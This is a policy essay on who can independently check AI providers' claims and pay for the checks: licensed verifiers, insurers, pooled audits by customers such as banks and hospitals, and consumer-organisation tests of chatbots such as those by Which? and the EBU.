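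Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, answers that the government could take away a verifier's licence if its work "does not hold up in the field". Every IVO would also have to apply the same public standard, so it could not win customers by inventing an easier one. Under the bill, an IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risk, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had ignored it. Fathom takes no money from AI companies or any other corporation.

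Weil replies that officials would need to know enough to second-guess the verifiers, and that if they did, there would be much less reason to hire verifiers. This point is strong but slightly overstated, because Gujarat's reforms, taken together, made auditors much more honest even though engineers repeated only a fifth of the readings.

A bigger difficulty is that catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO could keep its licence for years before an accident exposed it. Victims would also struggle to sue, because the bill protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

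The bill already contains part of a solution. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings, and doing so at random would come close to Gujarat's repeat readings, but the bill doesn't require it. Large developers would also pay the government a fee to cover the cost of a public register. Congress could fund the IVOs through a similar fee and let officials assign them to developers, which would answer most of Weil's objection.

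Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

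Connecticut went further in spring 2026, creating a pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. According to Fathom, which championed the scheme, AI companies can choose whether to take part, and those whose products pass get a seal of approval and evidence they can use if they are sued. The University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent. Weil expects developers to choose and pay their verifiers here too.

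The pilot could make some claims harder to contest. A hospital that sued a certified provider over wrong doses might have to argue against a certificate the provider had bought. Because the scheme is voluntary, companies that expect to fail can stay away, so people will learn little from the certificates about the products that most need a challenge.

### Insurers as paymasters

Weil would have the government require AI developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers assess the risks. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risks has to pay the claims, and one that overestimates them loses the customer, so insurers have a financial reason to be accurate that an IVO lacks. An insurer could hire the same specialists as an IVO, or an independent firm that would answer to the insurer instead of the developer.

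American car insurers offer the most attractive precedent. In 1959 they founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades. In 2012 it added a test of what happens when the front corner of a car hits another car or a pole. It first tested 11 models from the luxury end of the market and rated only three good or acceptable. The carmakers had not commissioned the test and could not withdraw from it.

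The institute works partly because insurers pay when people crash. Any insurer can read the ratings without contributing, but the largest ones cover so many cars that even a small improvement in safety saves them a lot of money, like the hospital chain that gains enough from the dosing test to pay for it alone. They also have no reason to hide the results, since a rating makes cars safer only if buyers and carmakers know about it.

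UL, which certifies electrical and other products, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, but manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil argues that this still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt, so they insist on a certificate they can trust. Much of the danger from advanced AI falls on people who didn't buy it, such as the victims of a cyberattack. By that reasoning, a provider-paid certificate would be more trustworthy for accuracy than for catastrophic risk. But buyers can insist on honest certificates only if they find out about dishonest ones, and pharmacists probably wouldn't notice the extra dosing errors.

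Insurers are moving away from covering AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. A few specialists offer cover. Munich Re, for example, evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages and insures its performance. But specialist policies usually cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and some of the lawsuits facing AI companies run into billions.

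CSIS mainly blames a lack of information. Insurers can't see which models their customers use, what they use them for, or whether they have the safeguards they describe. A fault in one popular model could also produce thousands of claims at the same time, whereas car crashes in different parts of the country happen independently.

These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, while Weil's plan is for the companies that develop it. But a law that requires developers to buy insurance doesn't make anyone willing to sell it. Weil points out that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses, and charged more because of the uncertainty. That may well work for ordinary harms, but Weil concedes that it would not work for the worst catastrophes, because an insurer that would go bankrupt anyway has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil would leave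 those risks to public oversight and shared liability among developers.

CSIS recommends licensing IVOs so that insurers have reliable information for setting prices. If that is right, insurers can't simply replace independent auditors, because they would need the auditors' work before they could sell much cover.

Insurers that pay for an audit may also keep the results private, because an insurer that knows more than its competitors about a model's faults can set better prices. The crash-test institute avoids this because many insurers fund it together. Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. Without such a rule, a hospital might learn about a problem only when its premium went up.

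A hospital that loses its cover because of the exclusions would have to pay for harm from wrong doses itself, so the test would be worth more to it, perhaps more than the $30,000 in the example. Before renewing its policy, the hospital could ask whether the insurer would restore cover for a model that passed the dosing test. An insurer that covered several of the 40 hospitals might find it worthwhile to pay part of the $200,000.

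## Auditing a provider jointly with its other customers

European banks have shared the cost of auditing their cloud suppliers since 2017. Many banks rent computing power and storage from the same suppliers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so they need to check the same data centres and security controls. In a pooled audit, several customers of one supplier carry out or commission a single audit and split the cost. The 40 hospitals could test the dosing claim this way too, but unlike the banks, they have no regulators who insist on audits and no contracts that allow them.

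### Why each bank has a reason to pay

In 2019 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common rules for the EU's bank supervisors, issued outsourcing guidelines that let banks pool their audits. A later EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), now governs technology suppliers. The EBA has proposed new guidelines for other suppliers, according to Linklaters' *EBA to extend its outsourcing guidelines to cover all third party risks*.

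*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) sets out the detailed rules on contracts. When a technology service supports an important part of a bank's business, the contract must let the bank inspect, audit and test the supplier. The bank can do this alone or with the supplier's other customers, using in-house staff or an outside auditor. It can also use the supplier's certificates and audit reports, but may not rely on those alone over time. The bank remains responsible whichever method it chooses.

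Christina Hepp, who manages audits at Commerzbank, says regulators treat a cloud supplier's controls as part of the bank's own and "expect us to audit these as such". Google's Urbas (2021) quotes her in a post, *Earning customer trust through a pandemic*.

A testing requirement can give hospitals a reason to share the cost of an audit instead of free-riding. If a regulator required each of the 40 hospitals to test the dosing claim, either alone or jointly, a hospital would pay $200,000 to test alone but $5,000 if all 40 split the cost. Without the requirement, it would pay nothing if the others funded the test.

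However, the requirement gives a bank a reason to complete an audit, not necessarily to find fault. Most of the banks want to keep using the service. Girg and Bahnemann (2018), in *Collaborative Cloud Audit Group*, describe their group of financial firms as designed to "enable cloud adoption", and finding a serious problem would make that harder. Still, a bank that overlooks a fault may have to explain itself to its regulator, so it has more reason to be careful than an auditor the supplier chose and paid.

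### Two ways banks have organised it

The group that Girg and Bahnemann describe, known as CCAG, began in June 2017. It ran a pilot audit of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, later that year and planned its first full audit, of Microsoft, for 2018. When it audited Google in 2020, it had 39 members, all European banks, insurers and similar firms.

CCAG's members send their own auditors. In the pilot, some firms were "passengers", who helped design the audit but left the fieldwork to others. For the Microsoft audit, the group accepted only "crew members", who each had to supply at least one auditor and one legal contact. CCAG also forbids members to share a supplier's results with firms outside the audit, so a bank has to help with an audit to read its findings.

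In London, the accounting firm Grant Thornton organises pooled audits. It developed its version in 2019 with Glenn Bluff, a member of the Worshipful Company of Information Technologists (WCIT), an association of technology professionals. In January 2025, WCIT announced that Grant Thornton had completed the first audit on behalf of several UK and global banks (WCIT, 2025). It did not name the banks or the cloud supplier, or give the cost. CCAG had been running pooled audits of cloud suppliers for years, although WCIT called this one the first.

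Hiring an outside firm costs money, but it lets a bank with no cloud specialists take part. The firm also has a commercial reason to recruit members, a job that nobody in Olson's large groups wants to pay for. Grant Thornton hopes to sell the next audit to the same banks, so it has to satisfy them, as the users of the result, rather than the supplier. Even so, the London group took about five years to get from a method to a finished audit.

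### How the hospitals could do it

The hospitals would first need an agreement on who can join, how they vote and who may see the results. CCAG has a standing agreement for all its members and a separate one for each audit, which sets the audit's scope and how many staff each participant will provide.

CCAG discusses the broad scope and timing with the supplier, then its members rank the risks and write the detailed plan themselves before sending it to the supplier. European cloud companies wanted a larger role. In *Response to consultation on recommendations on outsourcing to cloud service providers*, CISPE (2017) argued on their behalf that suppliers and customers should set the scope and method together, and that customers should bear the whole cost to keep the audit independent. But a supplier can compromise an audit's independence as easily by helping to set its scope as by funding it.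 If the AI provider helped to choose the dosing questions, it could steer the hospitals towards easy ones. The hospitals should invite the provider's comments on the plan but keep the final decision.

Access comes next. Every bank in a CCAG audit must already have its own contractual right to audit the supplier. The supplier confirms this and then waives its confidentiality terms so that the members can share what they learn with each other. The dosing test needs only ordinary accounts, but hospitals that wanted to see a provider's internal records would each need a clause like this:

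> The customer may test or audit the service, alone or jointly with other customers, using an auditor they choose. The customers may share confidential findings with each other and may publish a summary after giving the provider 30 days to correct factual errors.

A hospital is most likely to get this before it signs or renews a contract, but it may still fail. Another 2017 *Response to consultation on recommendations on outsourcing to cloud service providers*, written from the banks' point of view, reported that most cloud suppliers refused on-site audits and that customers found pooled audits hard to arrange. It suggested that regulators deal with suppliers directly, as the Dutch central bank had done in 2013 when it got Microsoft to make audit rights available in the Netherlands. Suppliers have since become more willing. AWS reports that CCAG's auditors did all their 2024 fieldwork on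 site, at two locations in Europe and North America. Banks probably could not have achieved this without regulators' support.

The hospitals could hire one auditor or do the grading themselves. If they divided the 1,180 dosing answers equally, each hospital would grade about 30, which would take one pharmacist 15 hours at half an hour per answer. They would then need only $82,000 in cash for design, second checks and legal advice, or about $2,050 each. A manager may find it easier to lend a pharmacist for two days than to get $5,000 approved. But 40 graders will be less consistent than two or three, so they would need a common marking guide, and some answers should go to graders at two hospitals.

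Before CCAG finishes a report, it checks the facts with the supplier. Each member then decides what the findings mean for its own business. The findings stay private. AWS announced that it had "successfully" completed the 2024 audit and listed the subjects covered, but it did not publish what the auditors found. A small company that uses AWS learns little from this beyond the fact that an audit took place.

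Restricting who can read the report discourages free-riding and makes suppliers more willing to open their records, but it leaves any false public claim uncorrected. The hospitals' test uses no confidential information, so they have little reason to restrict their report. As with a pledge, they should commit in advance to publishing it, because members who use the model heavily may become less willing to publish after a bad result.

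They should also decide in advance what they will ask the provider to do, and by when. DORA requires this of banks, which must respond to a supplier's shortcomings within a set time and check that the response works. The hospitals might agree to repeat the test on the next version and ask for a corrected accuracy figure within 60 days, though no law would oblige the provider to comply.

### Splitting the bill

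Forty hospitals of equal size can pay $5,000 each, but an equal split works badly if they differ in size. Suppose ten large hospitals would each gain $108,000 from the test and 30 small ones would each gain $4,000. The total gain is still $1.2 million, and no hospital would gain enough to pay $200,000 alone. Suppose also that each hospital's gain is proportional to its spending on the model.

| Arrangement | Each large hospital pays | Its net gain | Each small hospital pays | Its net gain |
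|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | $5,000 | $103,000 | $5,000 | −$1,000 |
| Only the large hospitals pay | $20,000 | $88,000 | $0 | $4,000, if it can read the result |
| Split by spending | $18,000 | $90,000 | about $667 | about $3,333 |

The small hospitals would refuse an equal split because they would lose money. A split by spending leaves every hospital better off, but the 30 small ones contribute only $20,000 between them, which saves each large hospital $2,000. Collecting 30 small payments could use up much of that saving. The large hospitals might reasonably let the small ones join for free and ask them to supply questions or grade answers instead.

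Spending is also an imperfect measure of how much a member benefits. A hospital may spend heavily on the model to write up appointments but rarely ask it about doses. It may also not want competitors to know what it spends. Members could instead report a broad range, such as "under $100,000", to an administrator who keeps the answers confidential.

Any formula for sharing costs should count work as well as money. In CCAG's early audits, each firm covered its own costs. BrightTALK's *Pooled audits*, a panel discussion with Commerzbank staff, refers to a compensation structure that reflects each member's effort.

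### Where joint audits run into trouble

A hospital that can join at any time for the same price has a reason to wait and see whether the audit goes ahead. CCAG avoids this by inviting firms before each audit and setting a deadline. For the Microsoft audit, firms had to name their auditors by the day before the first workshop. The hospitals could instead charge latecomers 50% more and return the extra money to the founders. This works only while the report is confidential, because latecomers could read a public report for free.

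Confidential reports can leak, and the risk grows as more customers join the audit. A leak gives free-riders the findings and gives the supplier a reason to refuse the next audit. A partial leak can mislead people, for example if someone passes on the error rate for children's doses as though it applied to all doses. An agreed public summary would make leaks less tempting and less damaging.

Competition law is a worry when the members compete with each other, as many banks and some hospitals do. They can usually share test results with little difficulty, but they run a much greater risk if they also share prices and purchasing plans, or agree to all drop the supplier. A lawyer should write the rules for meetings, and each hospital should decide for itself whether to keep the model. CCAG's practice of leaving each member to judge the findings separately is a useful safeguard here too.

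Members also want to know different things. Girg and Bahnemann illustrate this with two firms whose separate audits would take 100 units of work each. If 80 of those units are the same for both, the firms can do them together, leaving each with only 20 to do alone. With 39 members sharing the 80 units equally, each would do about 22 units instead of 100. These figures are illustrative, and the saving shrinks quickly when less of the work overlaps. If only 30 units overlapped, each of the 39 firms would still do about 71. A children's hospital could join the general dosing test and pay for extra questions about children's doses itself, at $100 an answer.

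The supplier may offer its own certificate in place of an audit. CISPE wanted the EBA to direct banks to certificates and existing audit reports before they tried anything else. This would avoid the waste of auditing the same controls for hundreds of customers. DORA's rules let a bank use a certificate only if, among other conditions, it covers the systems the bank cares about, is up to date and includes a test of whether the main controls work in practice. The bank must also be able to ask for changes to the certificate's scope and keep its right to audit. A hospital can check an AI provider's certificate in the same way. A certificate of good security management, for instance, would not show whether the AI gets doses wrong.

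### What customers have done together on AI

The City of San José, California, launched the GovAI Coalition in 2023 so that American public bodies could share AI policies and purchasing documents. Members can ask a supplier to complete the coalition's AI FactSheet, a standard form about how a product works and performs. The supplier fills in the form itself, so a city gets a clearer claim but no test of it. If a city later finds a false answer, it can point to a specific written statement, and other cities that received the same form can check it too.

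American universities go further through NET+, a programme run by Internet2, a technology organisation that serves them. In NET+, a group of universities evaluates a product and helps to negotiate the contract. Campus Technology's *Do It Once, Do It Well, Serve Many* (2021) reports that 117 institutions had contributed to at least one evaluation by 2021. The evaluations cover security, accessibility and legal compliance, and often take about three months. In *Beyond the Price Tag*, Motley (2026) reports that students at Indiana University estimated an average saving of about 500 staff hours per institution. Motley works for Internet2, which has an interest in a high figure, but the saving is plausible because each university would otherwise do much of the same legal and technical work.

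Only a few universities take part in each evaluation. Twelve took part in one that Motley describes, while nearly 600 institutions subscribe to NET+ services. The others benefit from that work, but the universities that do it get to shape the contract, which may explain why enough of them volunteer.

On December 3, 2025, NET+ began evaluating Anthropic's Claude, and Internet2 still listed the evaluation as under way in March 2026. This seems to be the closest a group of customers has come to jointly auditing the developer of a leading model. But it is a review before purchase, and the usual NET+ method would not check Anthropic's statements about jailbreaks or catastrophic risk. Anthropic is also an industry member of Internet2, as Internet2's *Expanding AI Access for Research and Education* announced, so the organisation coordinating the evaluation has a relationship with the supplier to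 protect. This needn't bias the result, because the universities do the evaluating.

Dutch schools and universities have obtained more from a supplier. Their IT cooperative, SURF, worked with the Dutch government's purchasing office to assess the privacy risks of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software. They found four high risks, and in December 2024 SURF advised schools not to use Copilot for now (VO Council, *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now*, 2024).

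After negotiations, Microsoft changed some practices and promised to change others. By September 2025 SURF had lowered two of the four risks to medium and the other two to low, and told schools they could consider limited use. The two medium risks were that Copilot's answers could contain inaccurate information about people and that Microsoft kept usage data for 18 months. *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025), by Privacy Company, the consultancy that did the assessment, adds that SURF planned to look again after six months. SURF also asked schools to send it copies of complaints about inaccurate personal data, an inexpensive way for many customers to build up evidence together.

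In May 2026, Microsoft's Kimmijser wrote in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* that the latest reassessment had found all four original risks mitigated or reduced. SURF had published its findings, so schools in other countries could use them without paying. It also had a large group of customers who might follow its advice, and European privacy law gave them a reason to want an assessment. Of these advantages, the hospitals could copy the published findings and the large customer group. But SURF was examining how Microsoft handled personal data, not the safety claims of OpenAI, whose models Copilot largely runs on.

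Banks are still preparing to audit AI providers jointly. FINOS's *Common Cloud Controls* (2026), from a foundation that develops shared software and standards for finance, says that financial firms keep rebuilding the same evidence about the same cloud controls. BizTech (2025) reported in November that financial firms were drafting a common set of controls for AI services. A shared list would make it easier to agree on the scope of an audit, but someone would still have to carry it out.

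### The broadcasters' test

In 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries ran one of the largest joint tests of AI products, examining how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The BBC led the work and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the broadcasters' association, coordinated it. The broadcasters took part as news sources rather than as customers, because they were worried that the assistants were misrepresenting their reporting. They used the free public versions and had no inside access to the models.

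Each broadcaster put the same 30 questions, translated where necessary, to the four assistants, so it had about 120 answers to grade. Its journalists judged whether each answer was accurate, was supported by the cited sources, separated opinion from fact, and gave enough context. Broadcasters could also add their own questions, much as a children's hospital could add questions to the dosing test. The study covered 3,113 questions in total, and its main results come from 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

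EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 45% of those answers had at least one significant problem. Poor sourcing was the most common, affecting 31%, while 20% had significant accuracy problems. Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. In the BBC's own results, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

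The broadcasters had an interest in the outcome because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. They also asked the assistants to use their own reporting where possible, which most people wouldn't do. The 45% therefore applies to that kind of request and isn't the share of all news answers that are false. These factors are less likely to explain the large gap between Gemini and the others, since all four assistants got the same questions.

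The study shows that a large group can divide up the work and publish the result without a provider's cooperation. An association organised its members, and each learned how the assistants treated its own journalism, which another broadcaster's test could not have shown. That gave them a reason to take part that the dosing hospitals would mostly lack. However, the providers remained free to ignore the group. The EBU and its members have since pressed regulators to enforce existing laws and looked for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an announcement by the German broadcaster DW.

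### What a model provider would have to answer for

No group of customers appears to have published a joint audit of a leading AI developer's safety claims. CCAG has audited Google as a cloud supplier, not as the developer of the Gemini models. AWS sells access to its own and other companies' AI models, but its account of the 2024 audit mentions only "selected AWS services" and names no AI product.

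A bank that used a model for an important part of its business would probably be best placed to change this. DORA's audit rights depend on what the service does for the bank, so they should apply to an AI service as they do to a data centre. The bank could then ask the provider to show that its security, testing and incident reporting worked as promised. Demanding evidence about catastrophic risk would be harder, unless the bank could connect that risk to the service it was buying.

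Pooled audits are also slow. CCAG's audit of Google took about six months and its 2024 audit of AWS ran from February to December, whereas GPT‑5.5 Instant lasted three months. An audit that slow would be of little use for checking a model's error rate. It would suit claims about a company's practices, which change more slowly than its models and which customers cannot test through their accounts.

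One such claim is that a provider followed its own safety rules before releasing a model. The Midas Project disputed this claim in OpenAI's case. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit that could check it would cost $1 million or more. If 39 banks split $1 million, each would pay about $26,000. But if the banks followed CCAG's rules, they would keep the report to themselves. The provider would answer to them and their regulators, while everyone else would still be relying on the original claim.

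## Leaving the test to a consumer organisation

Consumer organisations test products they neither make nor sell, and publish the results for people deciding what to buy. Well-known examples include Consumer Reports in the United States, Which? in Britain, Stiftung Warentest in Germany and CHOICE in Australia. If one of them tested the dosing claim, the 40 hospitals would pay nothing, and the provider would have no hospital to punish for a bad result. But the hospitals would not control what the organisation tested or when.

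Free-riding threatens consumer organisations too, because people can hear about a test result without paying for it. These organisations have lasted for decades by finding ways to charge for their results.

### How testers get people to pay

Consumer organisations mainly make money from their tests by giving away the main result and selling the details. A newspaper may report which washing machine came top, but readers who want to compare the others need a subscription. Stiftung Warentest has more than 140,000 paid subscriptions to its website, where people can filter its product databases. Its two magazines have a combined paid circulation of 470,000.

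A subscription also bundles many tests. Many people who wouldn't pay for a single test of kettles will pay a yearly fee to look up whatever they are buying. Consumer Reports has 4.59 million members, so the $200,000 dosing test would cost each of them about four cents.

Subscriptions are still the largest source of income in Consumer Reports' recent *Financials*, Which?'s *Annual Report and Financial Statements of the Consumers’ Association* (2025) and CHOICE's *Financial Report* (2025).

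| Organisation | Year to | Total income | Where it came from | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Reports | May 2025 | $244.4 million | $208.3 million from subscriptions and other sales; $32.5 million in contributions | 4.59 million, down about 5% |
| Which? | June 2025 | £83.7 million | Mostly subscriptions; £21 million from other commercial sources | 500,063, down 4.1% |
| CHOICE | June 2025 | A$24.2 million | A$19.1 million from membership; A$1.3 million from licence fees | Just over 203,000, up 3% |

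Donations are an important source of income for Consumer Reports but not for Which?, whose parent charity received £30,000 in donations and legacies that year, according to the Charity Commission's *Consumers' Association*.

Some governments also pay, so taxpayers who never read a test bear part of the cost. The German parliament set up Stiftung Warentest in 1964, and it received federal money every year until 2023. In its *Jahresbericht 2016* (2016), Stiftung Warentest welcomed a decision to enlarge its endowment so that investment income could eventually replace the annual grant. Its *Jahresbericht 2023* (2023) reported that the endowment was complete and the grant had ended. In Austria, the state agreed to give the consumer organisation VKI an average of about €3.77 million a year from 2023 to 2025, according to a document from the Austrian Parliament.

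### Which income could compromise a tester

The most obvious danger is money from the companies being tested. Which? and CHOICE both charge companies a licence fee to advertise their products' good results. They also earn affiliate commissions from shops when readers follow a link and buy something. The licence fees give a tester a reason to find a winner in every category, and the commissions give it a reason to recommend products that readers can buy online.

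CHOICE bars licensees from any involvement in its testing and says that commissions never influence its ratings. Its accounts give this some support. Licence income fell from A$1.7 million to A$1.3 million in the year to June 2025 because fewer categories produced a clear winner, so CHOICE apparently accepted lower income rather than name a winner that its tests didn't support. CHOICE (2025) told its voting members that licences then brought in A$1.224 million in just the first two months of the next financial year.

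CHOICE also tests products for companies that want advice on improving them, and for government departments. Licence fees, outside testing and affiliate commissions together made up about 9% of its income. At Which?, about a quarter of income came from sources other than subscriptions, and that share is growing. Consumer Reports' summary accounts combine subscriptions with other sales, so they don't show how much it earns from commissions.

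Licensing an endorsement would be riskier for an AI model than for a mattress, because a mattress company sells the product that the organisation tested, while an AI provider could replace the model and keep advertising the endorsement. The organisation would have to tie each licence to a particular version of the model and withdraw it when the version changed.

People who don't fund the tests can also influence them. Stiftung Warentest's advisory council can veto planned tests, and industry representatives, consumer representatives and independent experts each hold six of its 18 seats. This lets companies comment before a test and probably produces some useful technical criticism, but the council could also block a test of an AI product that a deployer wants.

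Subscriptions are safer, but they push testers towards products that many members buy. The dosing claim interests a few hundred pharmacists, so no consumer magazine will gain many readers by testing it.

### Sharing the cost again between countries

National consumer organisations have a problem similar to the hospitals'. The same television is often sold in both Germany and Britain, so the consumer organisation in each country could save money by waiting for the other to test it. International Consumer Research and Testing (ICRT), which consumer organisations own jointly, lets them run one test and split the cost.

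Members buy a share in ICRT and then pay an annual fee. ICRT's *Application for membership of International Consumer Research & Testing Ltd* gives the prices for 2021, which rise each year with an index:

| Class of member | One-time price of a share | Annual fee in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| A | €60,000 | €143,424 |
| B | €10,371 | €33,032 in Europe; €14,682 elsewhere |
| C | €16 | €6,000 |

Each A member appoints a director to ICRT's board, so the organisations that pay most also have the most control. A C member pays about 4% of what an A member pays. This resembles the hospitals' split by spending. BEUC, the Brussels federation of European consumer organisations, uses a simpler formula. According to its *Financial Information*, full members pay 0.45% of their income and affiliates pay 0.30%.

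ICRT's undated page *Our Work* says joint testing saves a member around 30% to 99% of the cost of running the same test alone. The range is wide because the saving depends on how many members join and how they divide the cost. Two members that split a test equally each save 50%, and 40 members each save 97.5%. A 30% saving would mean that one member still paid 70% of the cost, while a 99% saving would fit a small organisation paying a token share of an expensive test. For the dosing test, a member would pay $140,000 with a 30% saving and $2,000 with a 99% saving.

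Stiftung Warentest used joint tests in 2023 for televisions, smartphones, headphones, antivirus software and several other products. It spent part of the savings on testing more models, and in many categories it could cover nearly the whole market.

ICRT also bars its members from publishing joint test results free of charge. They must put the results behind a paywall or at least a registration page. If one organisation gave the results away, subscribers in other countries could read them there and cancel their subscriptions. Members may not accept advertising either.

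AI models seem well suited to joint testing because people in many countries use the same ones, but each country would need its own questions and graders for tax and tenancy, where the right answers differ between countries. Questions about symptoms or medicines would need fewer changes.

### What Which? found when it tested six AI tools

In November 2025 Which? published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Perplexity and the AI Overviews that Google places above its search results. In September it had asked each tool 40 questions on four subjects: money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. One question in each subject contained a deliberate mistake or garbled wording. Researchers used a British internet connection, opened a clean browser each time and reset the computer to the same state between runs.

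Which? experts, including staff from its money and legal helplines, marked every answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Ethical responsibility covered whether a tool gave clear warnings, such as advice to see a doctor. Google showed an AI Overview for only 28 of the questions, so the experts marked 228 answers and adjusted that tool's score.

| Tool | Score out of 100 | Company's response |
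|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71 | None |
| Google AI Overviews | 70 | Google uses examples of misread web pages to improve the feature |
| Gemini | 69 | The app reminds people to check answers and recommends professionals for sensitive topics |
| Copilot | 68 | Answers include links; people should verify them |
| ChatGPT | 64 | People should switch on the search tool; GPT-5 is OpenAI's most accurate model yet |
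| Meta AI | 55 | No comment |

In one trick question, researchers asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for ISAs (tax-free savings accounts), when the allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* reports that Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it. ChatGPT also wrongly claimed that travel insurance was compulsory for British visitors to Europe's Schengen area. When researchers asked about tax refunds, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to the government's free service but also to companies that charge high fees.

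These mistakes could cost someone money, and Which? found them without help from the companies. Its scores are less informative because they combine accuracy with qualities such as clarity, so a score of 64 does not mean that 36% of the answers were wrong. Some marks also depend on what Which? would advise. For example, it criticised Gemini for suggesting that a customer withhold money from a bad builder, which is a questionable tactic but not a factual error.

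The top four tools' scores are too close to rank them with much confidence. If all 40 questions counted equally, scoring 40 points higher on one answer would raise a tool's overall score by one point. Meta AI's last place looks much more secure.

The test was also far too small to check a claim like the hospital's. A model that got 2% of dosing questions wrong would have about a 45% chance of answering 40 of them without a mistake. Which? was looking for common and serious faults, and a small sample is enough to find those.

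No company announced a correction to any particular answer. Google came closest by promising to learn from such examples. The improved model OpenAI mentioned in its reply was probably the one Which? had just criticised, because OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August, a month before the test. The companies could respond this mildly partly because Which? had not tested a precise claim. Several of them already warn users that their tools make mistakes, and finding mistakes does not contradict that warning. Which? could have put them under more pressure by testing an advertised accuracy figure.

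### Testing chatbots as doctors

In the summer of 2026, Stiftung Warentest ran a test closer to the hospitals' concerns, giving five chatbots the symptoms of common illnesses. ChatGPT did best, but Kurier's *ChatGPT als Arzt?* (2026) warned readers not to rely on the answers. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Diagnose mit KI* (2026) presented the same test as a guide to which systems give helpful information. Both descriptions can be true, but whether someone trusts a chatbot might depend on which one they read.

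ChatGPT had come fifth out of six in the Which? test ten months earlier. The model had changed between the two tests, and questions about symptoms are very different from questions about British tax rules. A deployer should therefore look for a test that resembles its own use before considering the rankings. A hospital would learn little even from the symptom test about how well a model answers its pharmacists' dosing questions, though the results could help it decide what to tell patients who consult ChatGPT at home.

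Neither test seems to have led a provider to announce a specific change. Providers may have fixed some of the faults quietly, since the Which? article gave them several examples for free. But they replace their models so often that an outsider would struggle to tell a fix from an ordinary update.

### How crash tests became a rating that carmakers design for

Consumer testers have had much more influence over cars. In 1994 Britain's Transport Research Laboratory proposed to the government a programme to crash-test new cars and publish the results. This programme became the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which released its first ratings in February 1997. ICRT was among the first organisations to join, along with Sweden's road authority and the FIA, an international federation of motoring clubs.

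Buyers could already assume that a new car met the legal minimum, but had little way of comparing the safety of different cars. Euro NCAP crashed competing models in the same way and rated them with stars. The Rover 100 got one star, and Rover stopped making it before the end of the year. Carmakers complained that the standard was too severe for any car to earn four stars for protecting its occupants. Volvo's S40 earned four that July, and in 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five.

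A company can design a product to do well in a test without making it any better in use. In 2002, Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall used Swedish crashes between two cars to check whether cars with more stars protected people better on the road. They found that the risk of serious or fatal injury was roughly 30% lower in cars with three or four stars than in cars with two stars or no rating.

Magazine subscriptions could hardly have paid for Euro NCAP's crash tests. Every test destroys a new car, and the testers need a specialised laboratory. European governments had already spent years developing the test methods, and Britain's transport department backed the first round. Governments, motoring clubs and consumer organisations have since sponsored tests as Euro NCAP members. Carmakers can also pay to have their models rated, but they must accept Euro NCAP's methods. In the United States, insurers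 paid for comparable tests because they bore the cost of crashes.

An AI rating would be much cheaper per test. Marking the 228 answers in the Which? test would cost $22,800 at the $100 an answer assumed for the dosing test. Repeating it every three months would cost about $91,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the $97.4 million that Consumer Reports spent on developing content in the year to May 2025.

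The harder part would be agreeing on what to measure and getting providers to care about the result. Governments helped Euro NCAP with both by developing the tests and backing the ratings. Buyers also cared enough about safety to choose a different car. A chatbot's users often pay nothing and may never notice its mistakes, so a provider could lose far fewer customers over a poor rating than Rover did.

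AI providers could also prepare for a test in a less useful way than carmakers do. A car with a stronger frame will protect people in many real crashes, but a model trained on the published questions might learn only the answers to those questions. A rating body should therefore publish its marking rules but keep most of its questions secret and replace them regularly.

### Which claims to take to a consumer organisation

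A consumer organisation suits cases where the fault shows up in an ordinary answer and the product has a mass market. It can open an account like anyone else, and Stiftung Warentest already buys products anonymously and uses services covertly. The provider has little chance to give the organisation a special version or threaten its business, and the organisation has experts and lawyers to handle complaints. It also takes on a legal risk that a hospital would otherwise face. Mistakes can be expensive even for an experienced tester. A German court has held Stiftung Warentest liable to a manufacturer for a flawed test of smoke alarms.

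Testing by a consumer organisation is a poor fit for most business uses. A company may reach the model through an API, add its own documents and instructions, and give it to a few dozen specialists. A test of the public chatbot would reveal little about that system. A consumer organisation also could not settle a dispute like the Midas Project's with OpenAI, which depends on internal records.

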